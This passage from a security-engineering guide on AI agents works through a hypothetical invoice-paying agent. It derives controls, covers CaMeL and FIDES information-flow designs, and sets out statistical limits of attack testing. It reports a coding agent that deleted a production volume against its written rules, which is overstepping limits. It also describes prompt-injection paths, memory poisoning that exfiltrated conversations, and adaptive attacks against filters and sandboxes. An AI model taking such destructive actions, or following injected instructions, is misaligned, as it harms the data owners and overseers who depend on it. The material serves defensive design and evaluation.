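Deletions also seemed easier to undo than they were. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee points out that this was in the API documentation. A customer could have checked the assumption by reading one page. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour window now applies to both routes, which makes the assumption true.

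When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence about what caused its behaviour, but the incident itself shows that written rules didn't stop the deletion.

### Two hypothetical scenarios

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as joint guidance. Two of its invented scenarios depend on permissions that nobody looked at again.

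In the first, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents start relying on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and can now change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. The organisation had assumed that a tool with a minor job could do only minor damage, but the damage depended on the permissions of the agent that used it.

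The second scenario concerns an agent that handles customer support tickets. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps using stored permission decisions, even for sensitive account functions that should need a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The permission decisions may have been correct at start-up, but the organisation assumed, without stating it, that they would stay correct.

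Both scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how such failures could happen but not how common they are. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would arguably rule out the invoice agent.

### Six assumptions that recur

Six kinds of assumption account for most of these failures. The table pairs each with a question a team can ask about its own design.

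| Hidden assumption | Where it failed | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model will refuse | PocketOS, Anthropic's tests | If it doesn't, what stops the action? |
| The network is closed | Anthropic's tests | Has anyone tried to get out from inside? |
| Internal content is safe | Copilot | Who can write to each place the agent reads? |
| Permission at start-up still holds | The agencies' support agent (hypothetical) | If someone withdraws a permission now, does the next action fail? |
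| A second model fails independently | Anthropic's monitors | What do both models read? |
| The credential is used only for its purpose | PocketOS | What else would it allow? |

Internal content includes whatever the agent has saved. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which text from an untrusted document entered ChatGPT's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker.

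The question about credentials also applies to tools. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for a common network diagnostic command that an attacker could also use to send data out.

Many of these assumptions were reasonable before agents arrived. People who receive a strange email don't usually respond by searching the company's files for secrets. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's interface was designed for scripts and for people who know why they are running a command. A token in an unrelated file was already a risk, but a deployment script would never have searched for it. A team that adds an agent to an existing system should be suspicious of anything that was safe only because of who used it.

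### Searching the invoice agent's design

The six questions help with familiar mistakes. To find others, a team can search its own design in four steps.

The team should begin by tracing every path from low-trust text to a lasting effect. Low-trust text is any text that an adversary named in an objective could have written. A lasting effect is one that remains after the run ends, such as a payment, a sent message or a changed record. If a path passes through a check, the team should also ask who can write the data the check uses.

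Suppose the company has added an obvious control for its payee objective. The payment service now refuses any payment whose account number differs from the one in the supplier record. Starting from an outsider's email, the team finds these paths:

1. The email leads the model to propose a payment to a false account. The check blocks it.
2. The email leads the model to put a false account number in the supplier record. A later payment uses the same false number, so the check allows it.
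3. The email leads the model to change the record, and an employee who pays that supplier by hand uses the false number.
4. The email leads the model to send a false message to a supplier.

The second path is the bank-change fraud again. It defeats the payee check because the agent can edit bank details. As in the attack on Amp, the software correctly compares an action with a list that the agent can edit.

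The path continues to the clerk, who, according to the register, sees each account number next to the confirmed one. The register doesn't record where the ledger gets the confirmed number. If it comes from the supplier record, the clerk will see the same false number twice and approve the payment. The fraud would then get past both the software and the clerk, so the power to edit bank details threatens the loss ceiling as well as the payee objective.

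In the second step, the team supposes that each component misbehaves and checks which objectives fail, without having to work out how the component could go wrong. For example, Copilot's designers could have supposed that some approved site leaks data and seen that confidentiality would fail, even if they didn't know that a Teams service could forward requests.

The register covers seven components, but going through the design again turns up two that have no row, the ledger and the purchase orders. If a purchase order is false, the agent may pay for something no employee ordered, and the clerk will find an order that matches the payment. With nine components and five objectives, the team has 45 combinations to consider, most of which take only a moment. It should also consider failures that share a cause, since a false supplier record defeats both the payment check and the clerk's review.

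The third step is to ask who could confirm each assumption. The payment service's supplier can say when the daily count restarts, and the ledger's administrator can say where its account numbers come from. The supplier records are harder to confirm because the head of purchasing, who owns that row, doesn't know suppliers' bank details independently. Only the supplier can confirm a new account number, and only if the company reaches the supplier by a route it already had, since the phone number in the email may be the criminal's. If nobody can confirm an assumption, the design has to stop depending on it.

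The last step is to ask what an update to a model or tool would change. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a security assessment holds only for the components it covered, so a change to the trusted components or the boundary around them calls for a new assessment. Suppose an update to the harness lets the model remember earlier emails. One sender's text could then influence how the model reads another sender's invoice, which the model's row for availability rules out. Or suppose the company adds a second agent that creates purchase orders from emailed requests. Outsiders could then influence the orders that the invoice agent relies on, even though nobody had changed the invoice agent.

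### When to stop looking

One objection is that this search never ends. Every answer allows another question, and no team can show that it has thought of everything.

A team can use its objectives to decide when to stop investigating an assumption. It can stop if the assumption's failure wouldn't cause more loss than the objectives tolerate. It can also stop if the adversary in the objective couldn't make the assumption false, and an accident is unlikely enough that the person accountable for the loss accepts the risk in writing. Otherwise, the team has to keep investigating or change the design.

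For the invoice agent, none of the five objectives depends on the model always signing its replies correctly, so that assumption needs no row. A corrupted compiler could break the payment service, but someone who can only send email can't corrupt the compiler, so one row signed by the head of finance is enough. An email sender can change the supplier records through the agent, though, and the payee objective tolerates no loss, so the company can't accept this path and has to remove it.

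The rule limits the work, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. The team may still have overlooked a component or underestimated the likelihood of an accident. Anthropic would probably have called an open network unlikely before July 2026. It is therefore worth checking any assumption that takes only a few minutes to test, even if it seems safe, and reopening the search when another company reports an incident, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

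## Deriving what the controls must do

The search through the invoice agent's design found a path the company can't accept, from an outsider's email through the supplier records to a payment. Several changes might block this path, so the company needs a way to check whether a proposed change secures the payee objective and what the company would still be relying on afterwards.

### The form of a security argument

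Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out in the 1990s how the specification of a system relates to what people want from it. Haley and colleagues later built their security arguments on the same relation:

$$D, S \vdash R$$

- $R$ is the requirement, which here means a security objective. It describes the world outside the software, such as who receives the company's money.
- $S$ is the specification of the controls. It describes only what they can detect and do.
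- $D$ is the set of domain assumptions, meaning everything the argument takes as true about people, organisations and other systems. The trust assumptions in the register belong here.

The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows from $D$ and $S$ together. $R$ must be true in every possible situation where all the statements in $D$ and $S$ are true.

$D$ is necessary because $R$ and $S$ are about different things. The payee objective concerns who owns a bank account, but a payment service can only compare account numbers. $D$ must therefore include an assumption that connects the numbers to their owners.

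An argument has a gap if $D$ and $S$ can both be true while $R$ is false. In the check from the previous section, the payment service refuses any account number that differs from the supplier record. Suppose $D$ contains only the statement that employees enter correct numbers. The bank-change fraud is consistent with both $D$ and $S$ but still breaks $R$, because the agent edits the record after employees have entered the correct number.

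The company could make $R$ follow by adding "nobody else changes the records" to $D$, but that assumption is false. A reviewer therefore has to check both that $R$ follows and that each statement in $D$ is true.

A control can also meet one requirement by violating another. A payment service that refuses every payment would meet the payee objective but fail the availability objective, so the company has to test each change against both.

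### Deriving the payee controls

For the derivation, the company makes the payee objective slightly stricter so that it covers every cause of a wrong payment, not only email.

**R.** Every payment goes to an account that a named employee has verified as belonging to the supplier being paid.

The company proposes three changes:

- **S1.** The payment service accepts a supplier number and an amount. It has no field for an account number, and always pays the account in that supplier's record.
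- **S2.** The supplier database accepts new bank details only from the logins of a few named employees. The agent can still read the records but can't edit bank details.
- **S3.** The bank accepts payment orders only with a credential that never leaves the payment service. Staff who pay a supplier by hand use the same service.

The argument also needs four assumptions:

- **D1.** On the day of the change, an employee had already verified every account number in the records.
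- **D2.** The named employees enter a new number only after confirming it with the supplier, by a route the company had before the request arrived.
- **D3.** Nobody and nothing else can use those employees' logins.
- **D4.** The payment service, the database and the bank work as described, and no administrator changes the permissions.

The reasoning then takes four steps:

1. Take any payment. By S3, it went through the payment service.
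2. By S1, the money went to the account number in the supplier's record at that moment.
3. If that number was there on the day of the change, an employee had verified it, by D1.
4. If someone entered it later, that person used a named employee's login, by S2. By D3 it was the employee, and by D2 the employee had verified the number.

D4 applies throughout, because S1 to S3 describe software that could be faulty. The model doesn't appear in any of the steps, so the argument would hold even if an attacker chose every word it writes. The model is therefore no longer in the trusted computing base for this objective. Neither is the harness, unless it can obtain an employee's login.

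D1 is easy to forget. The agent could edit bank details until now, so a false account number may already be in the records. The company can compare the current records with a backup from before the agent started work, and phone every supplier whose account number has changed since.

D2 is probably where a criminal would try next, by sending the false notice to an employee instead of the agent.

D3 fails if an employee installs a personal assistant that acts with the employee's login. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on NIST's August blog post, describes a warning that an agent running on a local computer with its user's permissions can easily end up carrying out a wide range of operations as if it were the user.

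### What the derivation leaves open

Suppose an employee ordered goods for 1,200 dollars and the agent pays the supplier 4,800. This can happen even if every assumption is true and every control works. $R$ still holds because the money goes to the right account. A dishonest supplier could cause this overpayment with an inflated invoice or an injection.

The company also needs a requirement that it never pays more against an order than the price an employee agreed to. The payment service can require an order number, check that the order belongs to that supplier, and refuse any payment that would take the total paid on the order above the agreed price. This also stops the agent from paying for a completed order twice. It adds the assumption that employees enter correct prices and nobody else can change them, which is plausible because the agent can only read purchase orders.

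A supplier could still send an invoice for goods it never delivered, because the argument does not cover delivery. If that matters to the company, the payment service would also need to check a delivery record, and someone would have to keep that record accurate.

The other four objectives lead to the requirements below.

| Objective | What the controls must do | What the company still assumes |
|---|---|---|
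| Loss ceiling | Refuse a 41st payment since the clerk last signed off the ledger, and any payment above $5,000 | The clerk signs off only after looking for wrong payments, and spots them |
| Confidentiality | Give the model one supplier's records at a time, and send replies only to the address on file | The addresses on file are right, and nothing carries over between runs |
| Availability | Process emails from known suppliers first, and pass unclear ones to a clerk | The model handles 999 valid invoices in 1,000 correctly, and few senders forge a supplier's address |
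| Third parties | Send only sentences that employees wrote in advance | No combination of those sentences amounts to a request for money or passwords |

Counting payments since the last sign-off solves the midnight problem that the register revealed, and the company no longer has to assume that the clerk checks every evening. If the clerk is ill, the agent stops after 40 payments. This delays further payments but costs no extra money.

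### Permission kept apart from the model's decisions

In the payee argument, the agent's permissions never depend on what the model tries to do. NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) applies the same separation to agents generally, in ten principles for managing their identities and access. According to Biometric Update, the tenets give each agent its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, people should become involved when the stakes rise, and a log that the agent can't alter should record its actions.

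For the invoice agent, this would mean an identity that is permitted only to read orders and submit payments by supplier number. The payment service and the database enforce those permissions. If an email leads the model to propose changing a bank account, the database will reject the change every time. Biometric Update quotes NIST as saying that "guardrails alone are insufficient."

The tenets don't determine which permissions to grant, and the bank-change fraud used a permission the company had granted. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, so a company can't assume that a product built on those standards meets them all.

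@IT reports a related idea from the August post, a "flight plan" that limits what the agent may do and that someone approves in advance. Approving one plan takes less attention than approving every action, which helps with the approval fatigue described earlier. The plan still has to rule out harmful actions, and whoever writes it needs the objectives to identify them.

### What each kind of control relies on

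A team can compare controls by asking what each would add to $D$. The table covers seven common families.

| Control | What must be true for it to work | Objectives it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions | The model follows them even after reading hostile text | None that an attacker might target, though they reduce ordinary mistakes |
| Trained robustness | The measured failure rate applies to this agent and this attacker | Those that tolerate some failures |
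| Classifiers | Hostile text differs from ordinary text in a way the classifier has learned | Those that tolerate some failures |
| Human approval | The approver has time, correct information and few requests | Those about rare actions that a person can judge |
| Argument allowlists | The list is right, the agent can't edit it, and harmful calls have different arguments from harmless ones | Those about who, where or how much |
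| Isolation | No route out exists that the team overlooked | Those about data or systems the agent never needs |
| Information-flow designs | Labels on data are right, and the tracking covers every route | Those about where data came from or may go |

The first three depend on how a model behaves, so the earlier injection results limit what they can contribute. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also wants enforcement outside the agent's reasoning, though it sells the infrastructure that would provide it.

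AI developers take a more mixed view. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry association, recommends against relying on detection alone. It also argues that deterministic controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers to lower attackers' success rates. This is reasonable as long as designers treat a classifier as making attacks less likely to succeed, not as guaranteeing that a security objective is met.

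A control can be reliable but irrelevant, like the sandbox that the invoice agent's team first chose. Joint guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", so it installs the patch and deletes the logs. A classifier that looks for injected text in outside content would miss this because the request came from a user. Limiting the agent's write access to the places where programs are installed would have stopped the deletion, whoever asked for it.

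Security guidance, including the agencies' own, often recommends several layers of control. Two layers protect an objective when each supports a separate argument for $R$, so that $R$ fails only if both sets of assumptions fail. The old payment check and the clerk's review don't meet this test if both rely on the supplier record.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

Information-flow designs offer guarantees for agents with more varied tasks than paying invoices. Two of the best known are CaMeL and FIDES.

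Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain that CaMeL builds on an idea of Willison's called the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. For the invoice agent, it might go like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the company's instructions. It writes a short program that fetches an email, extracts an order number and an amount, looks up the order, and submits a payment if the amounts match.
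2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the order number and the amount.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a policy, such as "the payee must not come from an email".

If the email also contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the instruction has no effect because the program has no such step. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false amount. The interpreter records that the amount came from the email, and the policy determines whether the program may use it.

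Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL does not always track exactly where each piece of data came from, although Frontier Model Forum gives such tracking as the reason CaMeL's guarantees are deterministic. In one of their constructed examples, a program has a variable that records whether a customer is rich, and changes it to "false" if the balance is low. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it. For a rich customer, the program skips the change, so the variable stays marked as public and an email that depends on it can leave the system.

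Their other example concerns the ordinary Python code around the interpreter, which retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so code that repeats such attempts could extract the whole secret one bit at a time. A guarantee about data flows covers only the flows that are tracked, and tracking all of them is hard, so Garby and colleagues don't blame carelessness for these leaks. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that would rule such cases out, and its developers have called formalisation a crucial direction for further work.

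### How FIDES does it

Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES at Microsoft, keep the usual agent loop, in which the model picks one tool call after another, but attach labels to everything in it. An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result. Once text from a stranger's email enters the conversation, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and a policy engine can refuse consequential actions from then on.

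On its own, this rule would stop most agents from doing anything useful after reading an email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The model sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents, so the conversation stays trusted.

When the model's next step depends on what a variable contains, it can query a quarantined model whose answer has to fit a fixed format. If the question is "Is this email an invoice?" and the only possible answers are yes and no, a hostile email can at most cause the wrong answer and cannot pass on an instruction. A policy can treat such narrow answers as trusted, but someone has to decide whether a wrong "yes" would do any harm.

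Costa and colleagues also define which tasks an agent can do without looking at the data. Let $A(x)$ be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the data is $x$. The task is data independent if

$$\bigcap_{x} A(x) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data turns out to be. Forwarding today's report to a manager is data independent. Completing every task in a to-do list isn't, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. An agent that keeps all its tool results hidden can do only the first kind of task. Submitting a payment takes the same steps for every valid invoice, but working out whether an email is an invoice or a complaint requires reading it.

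FIDES treats the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a malicious tool description. It also doesn't stop the model from making mistakes when all the data is trusted. As explained earlier, it blocks only direct flows of secret data.

Both designs need tool calls that a policy can interpret. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a policy can't do much with the clicks and keystrokes of an agent that operates a web browser. They describe another system, ceLLMate, which applies its policies to the browser's web requests instead, because these show what the clicks are for. The invoice agent already makes calls that a policy can interpret, such as "pay supplier 17".

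### Measured security and usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection in the benchmark, but every design they tried, including FIDES, let some attacks through when policy checks were absent. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. Those models are now old, and the system's designers ran the tests themselves.

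Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on newer models, using AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and nine attacks per task, with three repetitions. Some of the attacked runs didn't finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
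| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies blocked everything, but they also almost halved the number of tasks the agent could do. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are wide, about 27 percentage points either way for the runs with policies. But TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies through a programming language's type system, showed a similar drop, from 15 to 8 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's chat environment, when its developers switched the policies on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

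The policies are worth having even though the table shows that they stopped only five attacks in 622, because the benchmark's attacks are a fixed set. About two thirds of the pairings of task and attack need a tool call that the agent's program would never contain, so separating the two models already defeats them. An attacker who knew that the policies were off would concentrate on false values instead.

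The separation alone can also fail to stop an attack. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool and ran that tool. The file's text therefore controlled the agent, and an attack succeeded when there were no policy checks.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, which has a mathematically verified interpreter and always enforces its policies. Its programs can mark an untrusted value as trusted, but only in an explicit step that reviewers can find and examine. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

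In both failures, the user asked the agent to read a text file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different request for payment. Randori blocks the attack if it can't mark the file as trusted, but then it can't do the task either. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and placed it outside their threat model. Tracking data can't distinguish a false payment request from a genuine one when the user has asked the agent to obey the document.

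The invoice agent's routine work is very close to that case, because an invoice is a document that directs a payment. CaMeL or FIDES could stop an email from triggering an unexpected action, but someone would still have to decide which parts of an invoice may influence a payment. The payee derivation settles this by taking the account from the supplier record and the maximum price from the order. Once the payment service enforces both rules, an information-flow design would add little for this objective. It might help more with confidentiality, or with an agent whose tasks vary from day to day.

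*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems in which several agents work together, and includes a version of AgentDojo for testing such systems.

### When no outside rule can express the objective

Some objectives depend on judgement that fixed rules can't check, such as the purchasing agent's choice between vendors. If that agent spends 2,000 dollars a month on office supplies, the company has several options.

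It can narrow the task so that the agent compares only prices and delivery times from fixed fields, which leaves vendors no free text in which to hide instructions. The Frontier Model Forum cites a general version of this advice: avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. The invoice agent has all three, but the confidentiality controls restrict which private data the model receives and where its replies can go.

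The company can cap the loss. Suppose employees approve the vendors, whose prices for the same goods differ by at most 15%. Within its budget, the agent can then waste no more than 300 dollars a month, however badly it chooses. The company no longer has to show that the agent chooses well, only that the vendor list and the budget are enforced.

A control can make the effect reversible, for example by using only vendors that accept returns, or by holding each order for a day before sending it. The hold works only if someone reviews the order during that day.

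The company can add independent approval. The joint agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs a person's approval. Like the clerk, the approver needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Frontier Model Forum says approvals that people click through may create an illusion of oversight, which could be worse than no oversight if the company relaxes other controls because of it.

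Narrowing the task and capping the loss make $R$ easier to meet, while approval adds an assumption about a person to $D$. Of these options, a cap usually takes the least effort, because it needs no one's attention once in place.

If none of these options produces an argument that the person accountable for the loss is willing to sign, the company shouldn't deploy the agent for that task. For example, the invoice agent's team might also want it to negotiate prices with suppliers by email. One careless sentence could commit the company to a contract. No fixed rule recognises every such sentence, a sent email can't be recalled, and checking each draft properly would take a clerk about as long as writing it. The company should therefore leave negotiation to its staff.

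The company could decline and still avoid doing the work by hand. The joint agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping processes of little value. The company could ask its regular suppliers to enter invoices in a web form. Ordinary software would match those invoices to orders, and the agent would handle only invoices from suppliers who insist on email.

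### Low-risk tasks only?

Following the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would settle many of these decisions in advance. The agencies advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices and standards mature. The incidents described earlier support this advice. A simple rule also protects organisations where nobody can construct a security argument.

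The case for wider use is that agents are most valuable where they have real access. The Frontier Model Forum notes that restricting an agent's scope can make it less useful, and that some users are better equipped than others to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work. Its members sell these agents, so they gain from wider use. NIST, which does not sell agents, also presents its identity tenets as a way for organisations to adopt agents faster and with confidence.

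The two positions are closer than they look. Much of the agencies' guidance covers controls for high-impact actions, such as human approval and short-lived credentials, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would hardly need. The risk of a task also depends partly on the controls around it. Paying invoices was high-risk when the invoice agent could edit bank details. With the new controls, someone who can only send email can't redirect a payment, as long as D1 to D4 are true.

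Still, the agent moves money and reads confidential prices, so on a plain reading, deploying it goes against the agencies' advice. An argument like the payee derivation is a good reason to depart from that advice for one objective, but it doesn't justify a general exemption. The case for departing from the advice is weakest for availability, which still depends on the model.

The agencies also recommend phased deployment, in which the agent gets more access and autonomy as experience grows. The company can follow this part of the advice in full. It might start by allowing five payments between sign-offs, which limits the possible loss to 25,000 dollars, and have the clerk count the problems that occur. The head of finance would raise the payment limit only when the clerk's records support it.

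## Testing the assumptions and keeping them current

The payee derivation depends on four assumptions, and the company has little evidence for any of them. The register lists an untested contract as evidence for the payment service and nothing for the clerk. The company can gather the missing evidence in several ways, but each suits only some claims.

### Five kinds of evidence

Configuration inspection usually takes the least effort. The head of IT can open the supplier database's permission list and see whether only the named employees may change bank details. This shows what the settings are, but not whether the database enforces them. Some inspections also give stronger evidence than others. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Tencent that looks for weaknesses in AI software. For some findings, it fetches an exposed settings file and checks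 the contents, while for others it compares a version number with a list of known flaws. But 87 of its 1,443 rules report a flaw as soon as the scanner identifies the product, whatever the version.

Code review can reveal faults that a tester wouldn't think to try. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for hotels that share one database. During development, its access check accepted digits from any script, so a permission written in Arabic-Indic numerals opened the same hotel's data as one in ordinary numerals, although an administrator would have read them as different permissions. Reviewers can still miss faults, and their review doesn't cover code they haven't read.

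A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought of, but only within a mathematical model of the software. If the payment service in use differs from the model, the proof does not cover it, so it makes sense to attack even a proven design. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) backs one boundary with a proof and an exhaustive check of cases, then tests it against adaptive attackers and reports that none could authorise an action across it.

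Attack testing means trying to break the objective. A single success shows that the objective can fail, but a failed attempt shows much less.

Operating records can support claims about how often ordinary events happen in service, such as how many valid invoices the agent pays on time. They reveal little about attacks that nobody has tried yet. They also have to come from a source the agent can't write to. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns about an agent that produces a software patch, generates the tests for it, summarises the results and certifies that they are sufficient. A second model checking the work doesn't help much if it has the same prompts, tools and data.

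### Evidence that can't support its claim

Yang and colleagues sort the evidence for a weakness into four classes:

- signature evidence, such as a vulnerable version number;
- semantic evidence, which comes from reasoning about code or descriptions;
- behavioural evidence, which appears only when someone interacts with the running agent;
- statistical evidence, which takes many adversarial trials.

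Under the researchers' "evidence sufficiency principle", an assessment is valid only if its evidence is sufficient to establish the property in question. If a method can't produce the right class of evidence, running it for longer doesn't help. For example, an analyst can't read code to establish how a black-box agent will behave, or use one hostile prompt to establish that a model withstands a whole family of similar prompts. Although the principle also justifies the four modules of the researchers' tool, it is hard to disagree with.

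These classes cover evidence that a weakness exists, but to accept an objective, the company needs evidence that there is none, which is usually harder to get.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives an example of evidence that can't support its claim. An agent completes most of its tasks in a simulated environment with web applications and tools, and its developers conclude that it can safely use real accounts. The simulation may be well instrumented and easy to repeat, but it provides no evidence that permission checks would restrain the agent on a real account, and running more simulated tasks wouldn't change that. The results support only the claim that the agent can complete such tasks with the simulated tools.

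Singh and colleagues also propose a weakest-link rule. A reviewer lists every kind of evidence the claim needs, rates each as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and gives the claim the lowest of these ratings. Suppose the company tests its payment service thoroughly but never checks whether employees confirm new account numbers with suppliers (assumption D2). The evidence for D2 is absent, so the payee claim is unsupported despite the testing. The rule limits what a reviewer may conclude but doesn't yield a probability, and the argument could still have a gap even if every rating is strong.

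The company can also use the rule to decide what to test next. To check D2, it could send the named employees a false notice of changed bank details and see whether they phone the supplier.

### What zero successful attacks shows

Suppose testers attack the agent 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

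$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

$$\ln(1-p) \approx -p \text{ for small } p \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which would give a bound of 2.3% if the scenarios were independent.

By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who makes 300 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So a test with no successful attacks can't rule out a success rate high enough that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did would very probably get through. The payee objective tolerates no loss, so no number of clean trials is enough to show that the system meets it.

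The rule is more useful for availability, where the company accepts one late invoice in 1,000. To test that target, it needs about 3,000 valid invoices with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. At 40 payments a day, 3,000 invoices would take at least 75 days, so the company should probably start with old invoices whose correct handling it already knows.

It can test the clerk similarly, by planting 20 wrong payments in a copy of the ledger. Even if the clerk spots all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

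These bounds are valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 attacks are ten basic tricks in 30 wordings each. If the agent treats all wordings of a trick alike, the testers have in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Invoices have the same problem, since 3,000 invoices from 60 suppliers contain perhaps only 60 layouts. The company should report how many different tricks or layouts it tried, as well as the total number of trials.

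The bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested, so it doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who looks for attacks the test didn't include. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) therefore distinguishes attackers who know the defence from those who don't, and treats results against attackers who know it as decisive for any claim of robustness. Baig and colleagues write that passing a number of trials puts a bound on the rate of failure but doesn't show that failure is impossible.

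### Two zeros with different causes

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much the reason for a zero matters. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, classifies 22 entries from the agent-security literature by where their guarantee comes from:

- **L0:** the model's own word, such as "I checked it".
- **L1:** fixed rules that a designer wrote, such as a list of forbidden keywords.
- **L2:** objective facts, such as an event that the platform recorded. These can show that what someone checked was correct, but not that they checked everything.
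- **L3 and L4:** methods that cover every case of one precisely defined property (L3) or of a whole domain (L4), within stated limits. Yin places CaMeL and FIDES at L3.
- **L5:** complete coverage of everything, which Yin considers impossible.

Yin then compared two stacks of two defences each. One combines a prompt that tells the model to ignore outside instructions (L0) with a keyword filter (L1). The other combines a sandbox that restricts the parameters of each tool call (L3) with a gate that allows risky actions only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation (L1, using L2 records).

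The testbed had 30 malicious and 20 benign scenarios, and Yin ran each malicious one with 12 attack variants. An attack counted as successful only if it changed something, for example by moving money in a ledger. The last two rows of the table come from the banking part of AgentDojo, with 576 attacked runs per stack.

| Measure | No defence | Prompt and filter | Gate and sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
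| Successful attacks, Yin's testbed | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Benign scenarios completed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Model proposed the harmful action | 49.2% | 23.3% | 49.7% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo banking | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| User tasks completed, AgentDojo banking | 86.6% | 87.7% | 79.7% |

Both stacks stopped every attack in the testbed, but the prompt also stopped all the legitimate work. With the prompt, the model still proposed the harmful action in almost a quarter of cases, but it mostly left the details blank, so nothing happened. The model proposed the action about as often with the gate as with no defence, and software blocked it.

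Yin also let an attacker rewrite each failed attack after learning why it had failed. After seven rounds, attacks had succeeded in 83.3% of cases against the keyword filter alone, up from 20% for the fixed attacks, and in 30% against the sandbox alone. None had succeeded against the prompt alone or the gate alone, so success rates didn't distinguish the two even under adaptive attack. But the model had by then proposed the harmful action in 83.3% of cases under the gate and 36.7% under the prompt. The prompt's result could change with a different model, even if the defence stayed the same.

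The prompt stack leaked in none of its 360 testbed runs, which would put an upper bound of 0.8% on its leak rate if the runs were independent. On AgentDojo, its measured leak rate was 1.9%. These results don't contradict each other, because the attacks and tasks were different, but the testbed bound would have misled anyone who applied it to a bank assistant.

Three attacks got past the gate too, and all of them changed a password. The gate compared recipients with an approved list, and a password change has no recipient. Yin also found that the check never ran on emails, because the gate looked for a field called "recipient" and AgentDojo's email tool calls it "recipients". In the other three parts of AgentDojo (travel, office work and chat), the gate and sandbox did not significantly improve on having no defence.

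Yin describes the password gap as outside the guarantee's domain. That is fair if the domain was clear beforehand, but a guarantee can never fail if every breach counts as outside its domain. The conditions field in a register prevents this because someone has to fill it in before the test.

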